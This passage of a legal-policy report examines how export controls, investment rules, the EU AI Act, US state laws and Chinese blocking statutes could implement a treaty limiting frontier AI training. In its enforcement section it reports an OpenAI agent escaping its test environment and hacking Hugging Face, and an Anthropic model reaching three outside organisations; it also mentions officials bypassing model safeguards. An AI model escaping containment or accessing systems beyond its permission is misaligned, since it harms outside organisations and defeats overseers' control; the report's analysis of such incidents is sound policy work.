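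The proposal would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, explain that this is President Trump's favoured term for AI, so it does not mean superintelligence as draft treaties use the word. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the ban significantly more restrictive than the current rule, which allows many AI investments after notification. Deals of $50,000 or less and many purely financial investments, including stock purchases, would remain exempt.

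The FLOP thresholds would disappear. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, the Treasury recognised that AI was advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Most treaty drafters rely on such a benchmark, so they face the same problem. The Treasury can drop its threshold because it does not much mind if Americans stop funding harmless Chinese software. But a treaty that restricted every AI model would shut down an industry in its own parties' territory, so its drafters would have to revise the threshold regularly or find another test.

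Two other changes concern people and companies that cross borders. American executives of foreign firms would themselves have to notify the Treasury of reportable deals they knowingly direct. The definition of a company's principal place of business would expand to include where it carries out its main activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group links the broader definition to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in it. A treaty that defined headquarters only by where senior managers work would have the same weakness, since a few managers can move more easily than a laboratory.

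There is little evidence yet on how well the current US outbound investment rule works. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. The Treasury's 2024 cost estimate assumed 318 a year, triple the number of deals in its data, to be safe. Even the original 106 a year would have produced about 185 notifications over the same period. Investors may have avoided Chinese AI companies because of the rule, lost interest for commercial reasons, or failed to report deals. The Treasury has been looking for unreported deals but has not published a count.

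### A limit on computing power abroad

The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, came closest to limiting offshoring itself. It required licences to send advanced chips to most of the world, but offered large data-centre companies alternatives to individual applications. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the main alternative, a universal authorisation that let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in most countries under a single approval.

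The authorisation limited where a company could place its AI computing power, and the limits depended on the company's nationality, measured by headquarters. A company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least 50% of its total AI computing power there. It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and eighteen close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies headquartered in the partner countries had the same 25% and 7% caps but did not have to keep half of their computing power at home.

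These caps would not have prevented a frontier training run abroad. An American cloud company with a million equally powerful chips could have put 70,000 of them in a single country outside the favoured group. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would have performed 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The caps controlled how much computing power left the United States and its partners, but not how a company used it. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the parameters that training produces, starting with models trained on 10^26 operations or more.

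The rule never took full effect. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS's reasons were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that a senior official told BIS not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

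BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, including the statement on AI training and a warning about using Huawei's advanced chips. None of them capped the share of computing power that an American company could place abroad. The change shifted the emphasis from where American companies build data centres to whom they serve. An AI treaty would need to limit the training itself, because a company can comply with rules on both location and customers and still train a dangerous model.

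### When the recipient's nationality decides

Other American rules depend on the nationality of the person receiving the technology. The deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Californian laboratory may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer joins a project, unless the engineer is an American permanent resident. The rule does not restrict what the laboratory may build.

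In June 2026 the US government applied the same idea to finished AI models. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the order came from the Commerce Department after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

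Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. It argued that the government had shown it only a narrow bypass and that other public models could do the same things. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let officials screen users of its new model. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

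The shutdown shows how hard it is to comply with a rule about recipients, because Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A rule about the developer's nationality is far easier to follow, because a company knows where it is incorporated and where its managers work.

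The order also did not address how Anthropic had trained the models, and it would have let Americans keep using them. That may make sense if the concern is foreign espionage, but it makes less sense for models that are dangerous no matter who uses them, which a treaty on frontier AI would mainly cover.

### Chinese rules

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that leave the country and controlled items that Chinese citizens and organisations provide to foreign people and organisations. As written, the second part has no territorial limit, so it could cover a Chinese engineer in Singapore who gave controlled technology to a foreign laboratory. Like most American export controls, it depends on whether the item is on a list. It does not generally forbid Chinese citizens to work for foreign AI developers.

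The nearest Chinese counterpart to the American support rule concerns rare earths. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth mining, processing and magnet-making without a licence. The next month, during a trade truce with the United States, it suspended the measure until 10 November 2026. China could use the measure as a model for a nationality rule on AI, with very little redrafting, by replacing "rare-earth mining" with "AI training".

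China has also applied its rules to technology that moved abroad with its makers. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, by then based in Singapore, the Commerce Ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine the deal under Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. Rhodium Group says Beijing is building its own outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's. Under a blocking statute, the Chinese government can also forbid companies to obey specified foreign laws.

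### What an implementing law could borrow

The American rules supply useful wording. Their definition of "support" covers employment, finance and services, which makes it more precise than a ban on "assisting" a training run. People who supply money or labour should be liable if they know that a covered run is likely, even if they are not certain of it. The law needs no such knowledge test for the developer, which knows the size of its own run. For companies with foreign subsidiaries, the duty to take all reasonable steps is a workable minimum, and the parent should have to show what it did. A civil fine of up to twice the cost of the run would be a substantial penalty.

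The American rules protect one country's security by limiting the help its people give to rivals, which would not be the purpose of a law implementing an AI treaty. An American developer that trains its own model in a friendly country, on lawfully obtained chips, breaks none of the rules on support or investment, no matter how large the training run is or how poor the safety testing. A treaty law would have to cover such developers first.

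The rules are also not reciprocal. The United States chooses which countries are of concern, and China can do the same. If China barred its citizens from helping American laboratories, both countries would be using nationality jurisdiction lawfully, and each could still train any AI system it liked. Under a treaty, American and Chinese law would impose the same limits on each country's own developers.

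Governments can easily change these rules. The diffusion rule lasted about four months and the order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and both ended by executive decision. That flexibility suits a security policy that has to respond to rivals and trade talks, but other parties to a treaty could hardly rely on American limits that the executive could lift overnight. The implementing law should therefore put the ban and its exceptions in the statute and require notice to the other parties before either changes.

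## Foreign developers that serve the domestic market

A treaty party cannot use nationality to regulate a wholly foreign developer, but it can use a market-access rule if the developer offers its model in the party's domestic market. Such a rule usually applies to local firms on the same terms.

A foreign developer can leave the domestic market, and a market-access rule then doesn't apply to anything it does afterward, but a company incorporated in a state that is party to the treaty must obey that state's nationality rule even if it sells nothing there.

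### Why many lawyers call it partly territorial

When a foreign developer offers a model inside a state, that state may set conditions on the offer. These conditions can concern events elsewhere, such as how the developer tested the model before release. The legal scholar Joanne Scott called this "territorial extension" in 2014, to distinguish such laws from those with no territorial link.

In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected American airlines' challenge to an EU law that required them to surrender emission allowances for whole flights to and from European airports, including the hours over the Atlantic and the United States. The court reasoned that the EU could set conditions on landing at or taking off from its airports. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came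 from farms in other states. That case concerned relations between American states, so it is only an analogy for international law.

The argument gets weaker as the rule covers conduct less connected to the sale. A state that refuses to admit a badly tested model is controlling its own market. If the state also fined the developer for a different model that was never offered there, it would need another legal basis, probably the disputed effects doctrine.

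### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are established. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. The Act treats models differently from AI systems, which are working products, such as chatbots or recruitment tools, that usually contain a model.

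A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Much of this concerns training, so a Chinese or Californian developer that wants European customers needs records of a run that took place in its own country. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which may be before the run ends.

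The duties apply when a developer places a model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that phrase, though only the Court of Justice can settle its meaning. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples include providing a model through a programming interface, a mobile app, a cloud service or a public repository, or as a physical copy.

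The European Commission's *General FAQ* also considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An American insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide European claims would probably meet that test.

A developer can also enter the market through another company's product. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an application and sells the application in Spain. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the American company will probably be a provider under the EU AI Act, unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the guidelines treat the Canadian firm as the model's provider.

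Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy for ten years, and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models do not have to appoint a representative unless the models pose systemic risk. Officials can question the representative on EU territory, but the article does not make it liable for the provider's fines.

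### Output used in the Union

Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers (professional users) of an AI system, even without a sale, if the system's output "is used in the Union". Recital 22 gives the example of a European firm that sends data to a contractor abroad, which runs a high-risk system on it and returns the results. Without this rule, the firm could avoid the Act by outsourcing the work.

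The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article covers any output used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) calls the difference slight but material, and contrasts the trigger with the EU's data protection law, which depends on whether a foreign firm targets or monitors people in the Union. Under the article's wording, a Brazilian company that used an AI system to write a report for a local client could come under the Act if the client forwarded the report to Lisbon. A court might use the recital to avoid that result. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, doubts that foreign providers can predict when the trigger applies or follow it in practice.

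The output trigger adds little control over frontier training because it applies to AI systems, not general-purpose models. Many of the duties it would impose also will not apply until December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. To cover a model that stays abroad, treaty drafters would have to write a rule about the model itself.

### Copyright and training abroad

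The clearest attempt to make European sales conditional on how a model was trained abroad concerns copyright. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including those reservations. Under Recital 106, providers should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place, so that none gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

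Copyright is territorial, so American law governs the copying of a novel in Texas. Getty Images dropped its British claim over Stability AI's training because it lacked evidence that the training happened in Britain. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the resulting tension between the recital and ordinary copyright law.

A narrow reading of recital 106 of the EU AI Act avoids most of the conflict. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) points out that, under the Court of Justice's case law, a recital cannot directly create rights or duties. On that analysis, recital 106 helps interpret the duty to have a policy but does not extend EU copyright to the rest of the world. A German author could not use it to sue over copying in Texas, but the AI Office could ask whether the developer's policy covered its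 web crawlers there. Under recital 108, the Office is to monitor the policy without checking the training data work by work.

The EU AI Act does not provide for an automatic sales ban, but commentators sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives the example of an American developer that trained on a pirate website in Ukraine and could then no longer sell its services in the EU. The example draws on the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary.

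An implementing law should avoid this uncertainty by stating its geographic scope in a binding article. If a state wants to refuse models from unapproved training runs, the article should say that the approval requirement applies wherever the run took place.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

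The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for providers, reports that the Office expected them to have already appointed a representative and prepared their documents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists the recipients as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

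*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports a dispute that bears on the limits of the market trigger. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests.

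Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to that work. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both comments and notes that Euronews reported no finding of a breach.

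Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies. The official's theory is much closer to the effects doctrine, because the link to the EU is the damage rather than an offer to customers. But both companies already market other models in the EU, so the Office can at least question them as providers of those models.

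### The Korean, Californian and New York triggers

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies the Act to acts abroad that "affect the domestic market or users". Korean competition law has similar wording. A foreign developer that sells nothing in Korea can still come under the Act if its conduct has such an effect, although a regulator would struggle to show one for a model that nobody there had encountered. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent or face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

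California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" by its activity, as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition does not mention California, so read literally it covers a laboratory in Hangzhou that has never had a Californian customer. California's courts would probably not apply it to such a laboratory, because they presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct elsewhere, and the state could not sue a company with no connection to it. The law works in practice because many leading developers have their headquarters in California.

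New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The words "in part" could cover a model trained in Texas if a few of its engineers worked in Manhattan.

| Law | Operative words | A model trained abroad and used only by its developer there |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | "placing on the market" | Probably outside, with exceptions for some internal use |
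| EU AI Act, systems | Output "is used in the Union" | Covered only if output reaches the EU |
| South Korea | "affect the domestic market or users" | Covered only if it has that effect |
| California | "trained, or initiated the training of" | Within the words, but doubtful without a link to California |
| New York | "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state | Outside |

California's wording is the most useful of these for a treaty concerned with training, because the duty can begin when a training run starts. However, it needs an express link to the state, which New York's formula could supply. Korea's trigger is the hardest to plan for, because a developer may learn only afterwards that its model affected Korean users.

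### What a market trigger misses

A company could train a powerful model in a non-party state and keep it for its own research. Even if nobody bought or downloaded the model, the company could lose control of it or a thief could copy it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. According to the paper, the risk matters even more if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves, because much of that work would happen inside the company.

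The AI safety organisation Apollo Research considers internal models "not obviously" within the AI Act, but finds at least four readings that could include them. One relies on the rule about putting a system into service, which covers a provider's "own use in the Union". The Act might therefore apply if OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an internal system. A developer could avoid that reading by keeping the system out of its European offices. Another argument relies on the Commission's test for essential internal processes. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a product sold in the EU is arguably essential to that product. No court has ruled on either argument.

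SB 53 expressly requires the largest developers it covers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to address internal use in their published safety frameworks and to regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. An implementing law could copy those duties for companies within the state's jurisdiction. Neither a market rule nor a nationality rule would cover a company with no such connection to the state.

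Other developers release their models but avoid the regulated market. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans may use other firms' products that contain the models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that builds such a model into a European product may become the model's provider. The firm would then have to document training that it did not carry out and may know little about. This requirement puts pressure on the original developer only if European customers matter to it.

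Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, so the developer owes duties from that point. But people who have downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, and a withdrawal order will not remove their copies. Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. A European company that substantially modifies the weights may count as a new provider under the Commission's guidelines, which set the threshold at one third of the original training computation, but far smaller changes can remove a model's safeguards.

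Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, makes part of the same point about inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. The EU's threshold for systemic risk counts only training computation. A developer can improve a smaller model's results by letting it reason longer or by sampling many answers, so a task that once needed a model trained with 10^26 FLOP might need one trained with only 10^24. That model would fall below the threshold even if the developer sold it in the EU.

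Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. The ratings are based mainly on evidence from large commercial providers, and the mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari treats local use on consumer hardware as a limit on what they can cover. A treaty party could therefore require a foreign cloud service to monitor use as a condition of market access, but it would have no similar intermediary to regulate when a model runs on a user's laptop.

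### The case for making market rules compulsory

A treaty could leave market-access rules to each party or require every party to adopt one. The first argument for requiring them is competition. MIRI argues that without its import ban, foreign rivals could undercut the local developers that bear the treaty's costs. Recital 106 is based on the same concern.

Optional rules would also let parties undercut each other. A government that wants to keep unapproved models out might still admit a popular foreign one if its neighbour did, to keep its own companies from falling behind. A common duty removes much of that temptation.

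The second argument is that such laws put pressure on non-parties. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the phrase "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies adopt them everywhere instead of making separate products. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that the proposed AI Act would have some such effect. Later events have been mixed. South Korea adopted its own AI law and foreign developers have answered to the AI Office, but the EU postponed some of its rules.

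Bradford's theory suggests which conditions developers would also follow in other countries. A developer can cheaply add a label or block a feature in one country, so rules on labels and features need not affect other countries. Training a frontier model twice is far more expensive. If a large market accepted only models from inspected training runs, many developers would probably have the run inspected and sell the same model everywhere. They would do this only if the parties' combined market was worth more than the cost of compliance. It might be if the United States, China or the EU were in the treaty, but a group of small states could not expect much influence.

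The aviation case shows how such pressure can fail. After the airlines lost in court, China told its carriers not to join the EU scheme without permission, and the United States passed a law that let its government forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

### Trade law, withdrawal and small states

Non-parties could challenge a market rule at the World Trade Organization. Under its agreement on services, a state that has opened a sector to foreign suppliers must generally treat them no less favourably than local suppliers of "like" services. A non-party could argue that two chatbots that behave identically are "like" services, even if inspectors approved only one of the training runs. The state imposing the rule would invoke the agreement's exceptions for public order, human life and health, or essential security.

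The best guide to the likely result is a WTO dispute over shrimp, although it concerned goods. The United States had banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had required exporters to use essentially its own methods. The Appellate Body upheld a more flexible version in 2001. A rule that rejected every model from a non-party, like the import ban MIRI proposes, would therefore be harder to defend than one that let any developer qualify by having its training run inspected.

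A sound legal argument may not protect a party from retaliation. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, and governments can retaliate without waiting for a ruling. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. A small party that depended on American chips would have to take such a threat seriously.

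Developers may also withdraw from the market. Meta's licence excluded even the EU from a release because the company considered the rules too uncertain. A developer might not bother to apply for approval in a country with a few million people, since it would lose almost nothing by staying out. Local hospitals and firms would then lose a useful service.

Small governments do not have the staff to run such a system. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for AI supervision. Naming a contact point is far easier than evaluating a frontier model. The EU handles evaluation by making the Commission solely responsible for general-purpose models, and a treaty would need a similar arrangement.

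These objections are a better argument for a simpler duty than for leaving the matter to each party. The following clause is an example and does not come from any draft treaty.

> **Illustration 4 (market access).** Each Party shall prohibit any person from making available in its territory, for payment or free of charge, a model produced by a covered training run, unless the treaty's technical body has certified that run. Developers in non-Parties may apply for certification on the same terms as developers in Parties.

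A small state would only have to check a shared list, and the equal terms would strengthen a state's defence in a trade dispute. A careful developer in a non-party state could qualify even if its government had not joined. Trager and colleagues' proposal would not allow this, because it certifies whole countries. The developer would have to let inspectors examine its training run, so its government could still stop it from applying. The treaty would also need a starting date, because inspectors cannot observe training runs that ended years ago, and companies around the world already depend on the models those runs produced.

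## When two states' laws apply to the same training run

If a company based in Seattle trains a model on chips in Malaysia and sells the model in Germany, American law can cover the developer, Malaysian law the data centre and EU law the sale. Most such overlaps are harmless, and how much trouble one causes depends on what each law requires the company to do.

Often the company can obey both states' laws if it spends enough. If its home state requires a test for dangerous biological knowledge and the host state requires a cybersecurity audit, the company can do both and pay two sets of inspectors.

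The conflict is more serious when one state permits what the other forbids. For example, the home state might have joined the treaty and banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, while the host state has set no limit and has offered cheap electricity to attract the data centre. The company can still obey both laws by not training the model, because the host state allows the run but does not require it. But the host state loses the investment, and its government may resent that another country's law prevented the run.

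The company has no lawful option when one state requires what the other forbids. This conflict is most likely to arise over records. A home regulator might order the company to hand over a training run's logs to check how much computation the run used, while the host state's law forbids sending them abroad. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, for example, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

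In the closest real case, the EU was investigating the online retailer JD.com under its rules on foreign subsidies. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Justice barred everyone from assisting with the EU's measures. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) quotes the ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China. China could similarly bar people from assisting with a European request for training logs held in a Chinese data centre.

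Contradictory orders about the training itself are less likely, since governments seldom order a company to train a model. But a non-party could order a local company to finish a run if it had a law like the American Defense Production Act, which lets the president require firms to accept and prioritize defence contracts.

### How courts respond

American courts have sometimes found no conflict between two countries' laws when one permits what the other forbids. In Hartford Fire Insurance v. California (1993), London reinsurers accused of restricting the insurance that Americans could buy argued that British law allowed their conduct. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no conflict because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. Under that approach, a US court would apply an American ban to an American company's training run in a country that permits it,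 without weighing the host country's interests.

Other decisions rely more on comity, the practice of respecting another state's laws and interests without being strictly obliged to. In Timberlane (1976), a federal appeal court considered how sharply the two laws conflicted, the nationality of the people involved, where the effects fell, and whether an order would achieve anything. The 1987 Restatement based its reasonableness test on this kind of balancing. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of it in Laker Airways (1984), partly because judges tend to resolve doubts in favour of their own state. A judge in an AI case would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against another country's industrial policy, and two courts would be unlikely to agree on the result.

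Foreign state compulsion is a narrower defence, available to a company that broke one state's law because another state ordered it to. An American trial court accepted it in 1970 for oil companies that had refused to supply a buyer because the Venezuelan government ordered them not to. The company generally has to show a real order backed by penalties, and encouragement or a subsidy is not enough.

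Even proving that a state ordered the conduct can take years. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices, and China's Commerce Ministry told the court that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. The trial judge rejected this, and the buyers won about $147 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should give such a statement respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. In 2021 an appeal court dismissed the case on comity grounds. A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so an implementing law has to settle the question before the run starts.

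American cases suggest how courts might handle a conflict in which one state demands training records and another forbids their disclosure. In Aérospatiale (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against sending evidence abroad did not stop American judges from ordering a French company to produce it. Since France had hardly ever prosecuted anyone under that law, later judges often gave it little weight. In Société Internationale v. Rogers (1958), the Court was more lenient toward a company that had tried in good faith to produce records protected by Swiss secrecy law, but it left room for harsher treatment of a company that had "deliberately courted legal impediments".

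An AI law could apply the same idea before the run starts. The home state could require its companies to keep a copy of the logs at home during the run, and refuse to license runs in any country whose law forbids this. Because the host would permit the run but not require it, the company could obey both states by not training there. Some harmless runs could then not go ahead in countries with strict data laws. The rule also would not help if the host changed its law during a run, so the statute should excuse a company that stopped the run and reported the problem in that case.

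### Consultation and second trials

Governments can also agree on which of them should act. Under Article 4(3) of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, when several parties have jurisdiction over the same alleged bribery, they must consult if one of them asks, "with a view to determining the most appropriate jurisdiction for prosecution". The clause sets no deadline and doesn't oblige any party to give way. Governments can still coordinate when they want to, as in January 2020, when Airbus settled bribery investigations by France, the United Kingdom and the United States together for about €3.6 billion, divided among the three countries.

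An AI treaty would need a default rule for when consultation fails. If the headquarters state has the first right to license a run in a non-party state, it should also have the first right to prosecute, because it would already hold the application and the records.

Without such a rule, a person could stand trial twice. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids trying someone again for an offence after a final verdict, but the UN Human Rights Committee decided in A.P. v. Italy (1987) that this applies only to a second trial in the same state. Italy was therefore free to try a man whom Switzerland had already convicted for his part in exchanging ransom money, even though the conduct was the same. In Gamble v. United States (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that different sovereigns may each prosecute the same act. Chinese law also allows a new trial after a foreign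 one, though the court may reduce or waive the punishment if the person has already been punished abroad.

The EU is the main exception. Its members generally may not retry a person whom another member has finally convicted or acquitted. That rule depends on governments trusting each other's courts, and the United States and China would find it hard to accept. A treaty could at least require a court to deduct any penalty that the person or company has already paid for the same run.

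### Blocking statutes

Some governments respond to foreign laws by forbidding people to obey them. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, dates from a dispute over American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the Commission authorises it, European courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. The Commission updated the annex in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran.

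That year Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran, which sued. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has given the company an order. A company need not explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying listed sanctions, it has to prove another reason. The court also told the German judges to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses, given the American penalties it could face.

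The regulation did not keep European business in Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018 because it depended on American banks and shareholders. A European AI developer that relied on American chips would probably comply with an American limit on training even if EU law forbade it to.

China's Commerce Ministry issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese parties' normal trade with third countries, according to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*. The ministry made its first order under them on 2 May 2026, concerning American sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* calls this the move from "paper rules" to practical enforcement. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations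 to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions.

A broader measure had followed in April 2026, when China's State Council issued Decree 835. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains how it works. Officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper by considering international law, whether the foreign state has an "appropriate nexus" with the conduct, and the harm to China's interests or its citizens' rights. If they decide it is improper, nobody may implement it or help others to implement it. The government may put foreign companies and individuals that promote the measure on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas and fine them. Chinese companies that suffer loss can sue anyone who implemented the measure.

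An AI law limited to a state's own citizens and companies would do well on the nexus factor, since nationality is one of the firmest grounds for jurisdiction. It could still fail on the last factor if it caused China to lose a data centre. The officials have wide discretion, and they would have a better argument against a law that required American parents to restrain their Chinese subsidiaries than against one that banned the parents' own training.

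Suppose an American developer rents chips from a Chinese cloud company, then cancels the contract because the United States bans the training run. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a foreign company may be unable to cite a foreign measure as a reason for ending a contract with a Chinese partner if China has found that measure improper. The cloud company could then claim damages in a Chinese court. The regulations do let the Ministry of Justice approve exceptions for Chinese companies case by case, which China could use to avoid a clash over AI.

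China had used Decree 835 twice by late 2026, both times against EU investigations. The May case concerned the security company Nuctech and the August case concerned JD.com, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that the same decree affirms China's own extraterritorial law, so China does not object to the practice in itself.

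On 30 November 2026 the US government warned American companies about six recent Chinese decrees, including this one. Lee's *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that the warning lists punishment for complying with American export laws as one of the risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the measures were defensive and drew on other countries' legislation (Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026)). The claim about other countries' legislation is fair, at least for blocking statutes, since the EU had one 25 years before China had its blocking rules.

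The United States has been moving in the same direction, mainly over European and British rules on online platforms. In December 2025 it restricted visas for the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and several campaigners against online hate. *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (Kaye, 2026) calls this step unprecedented. In July 2026, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million, President Trump announced a trade investigation and promised that the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

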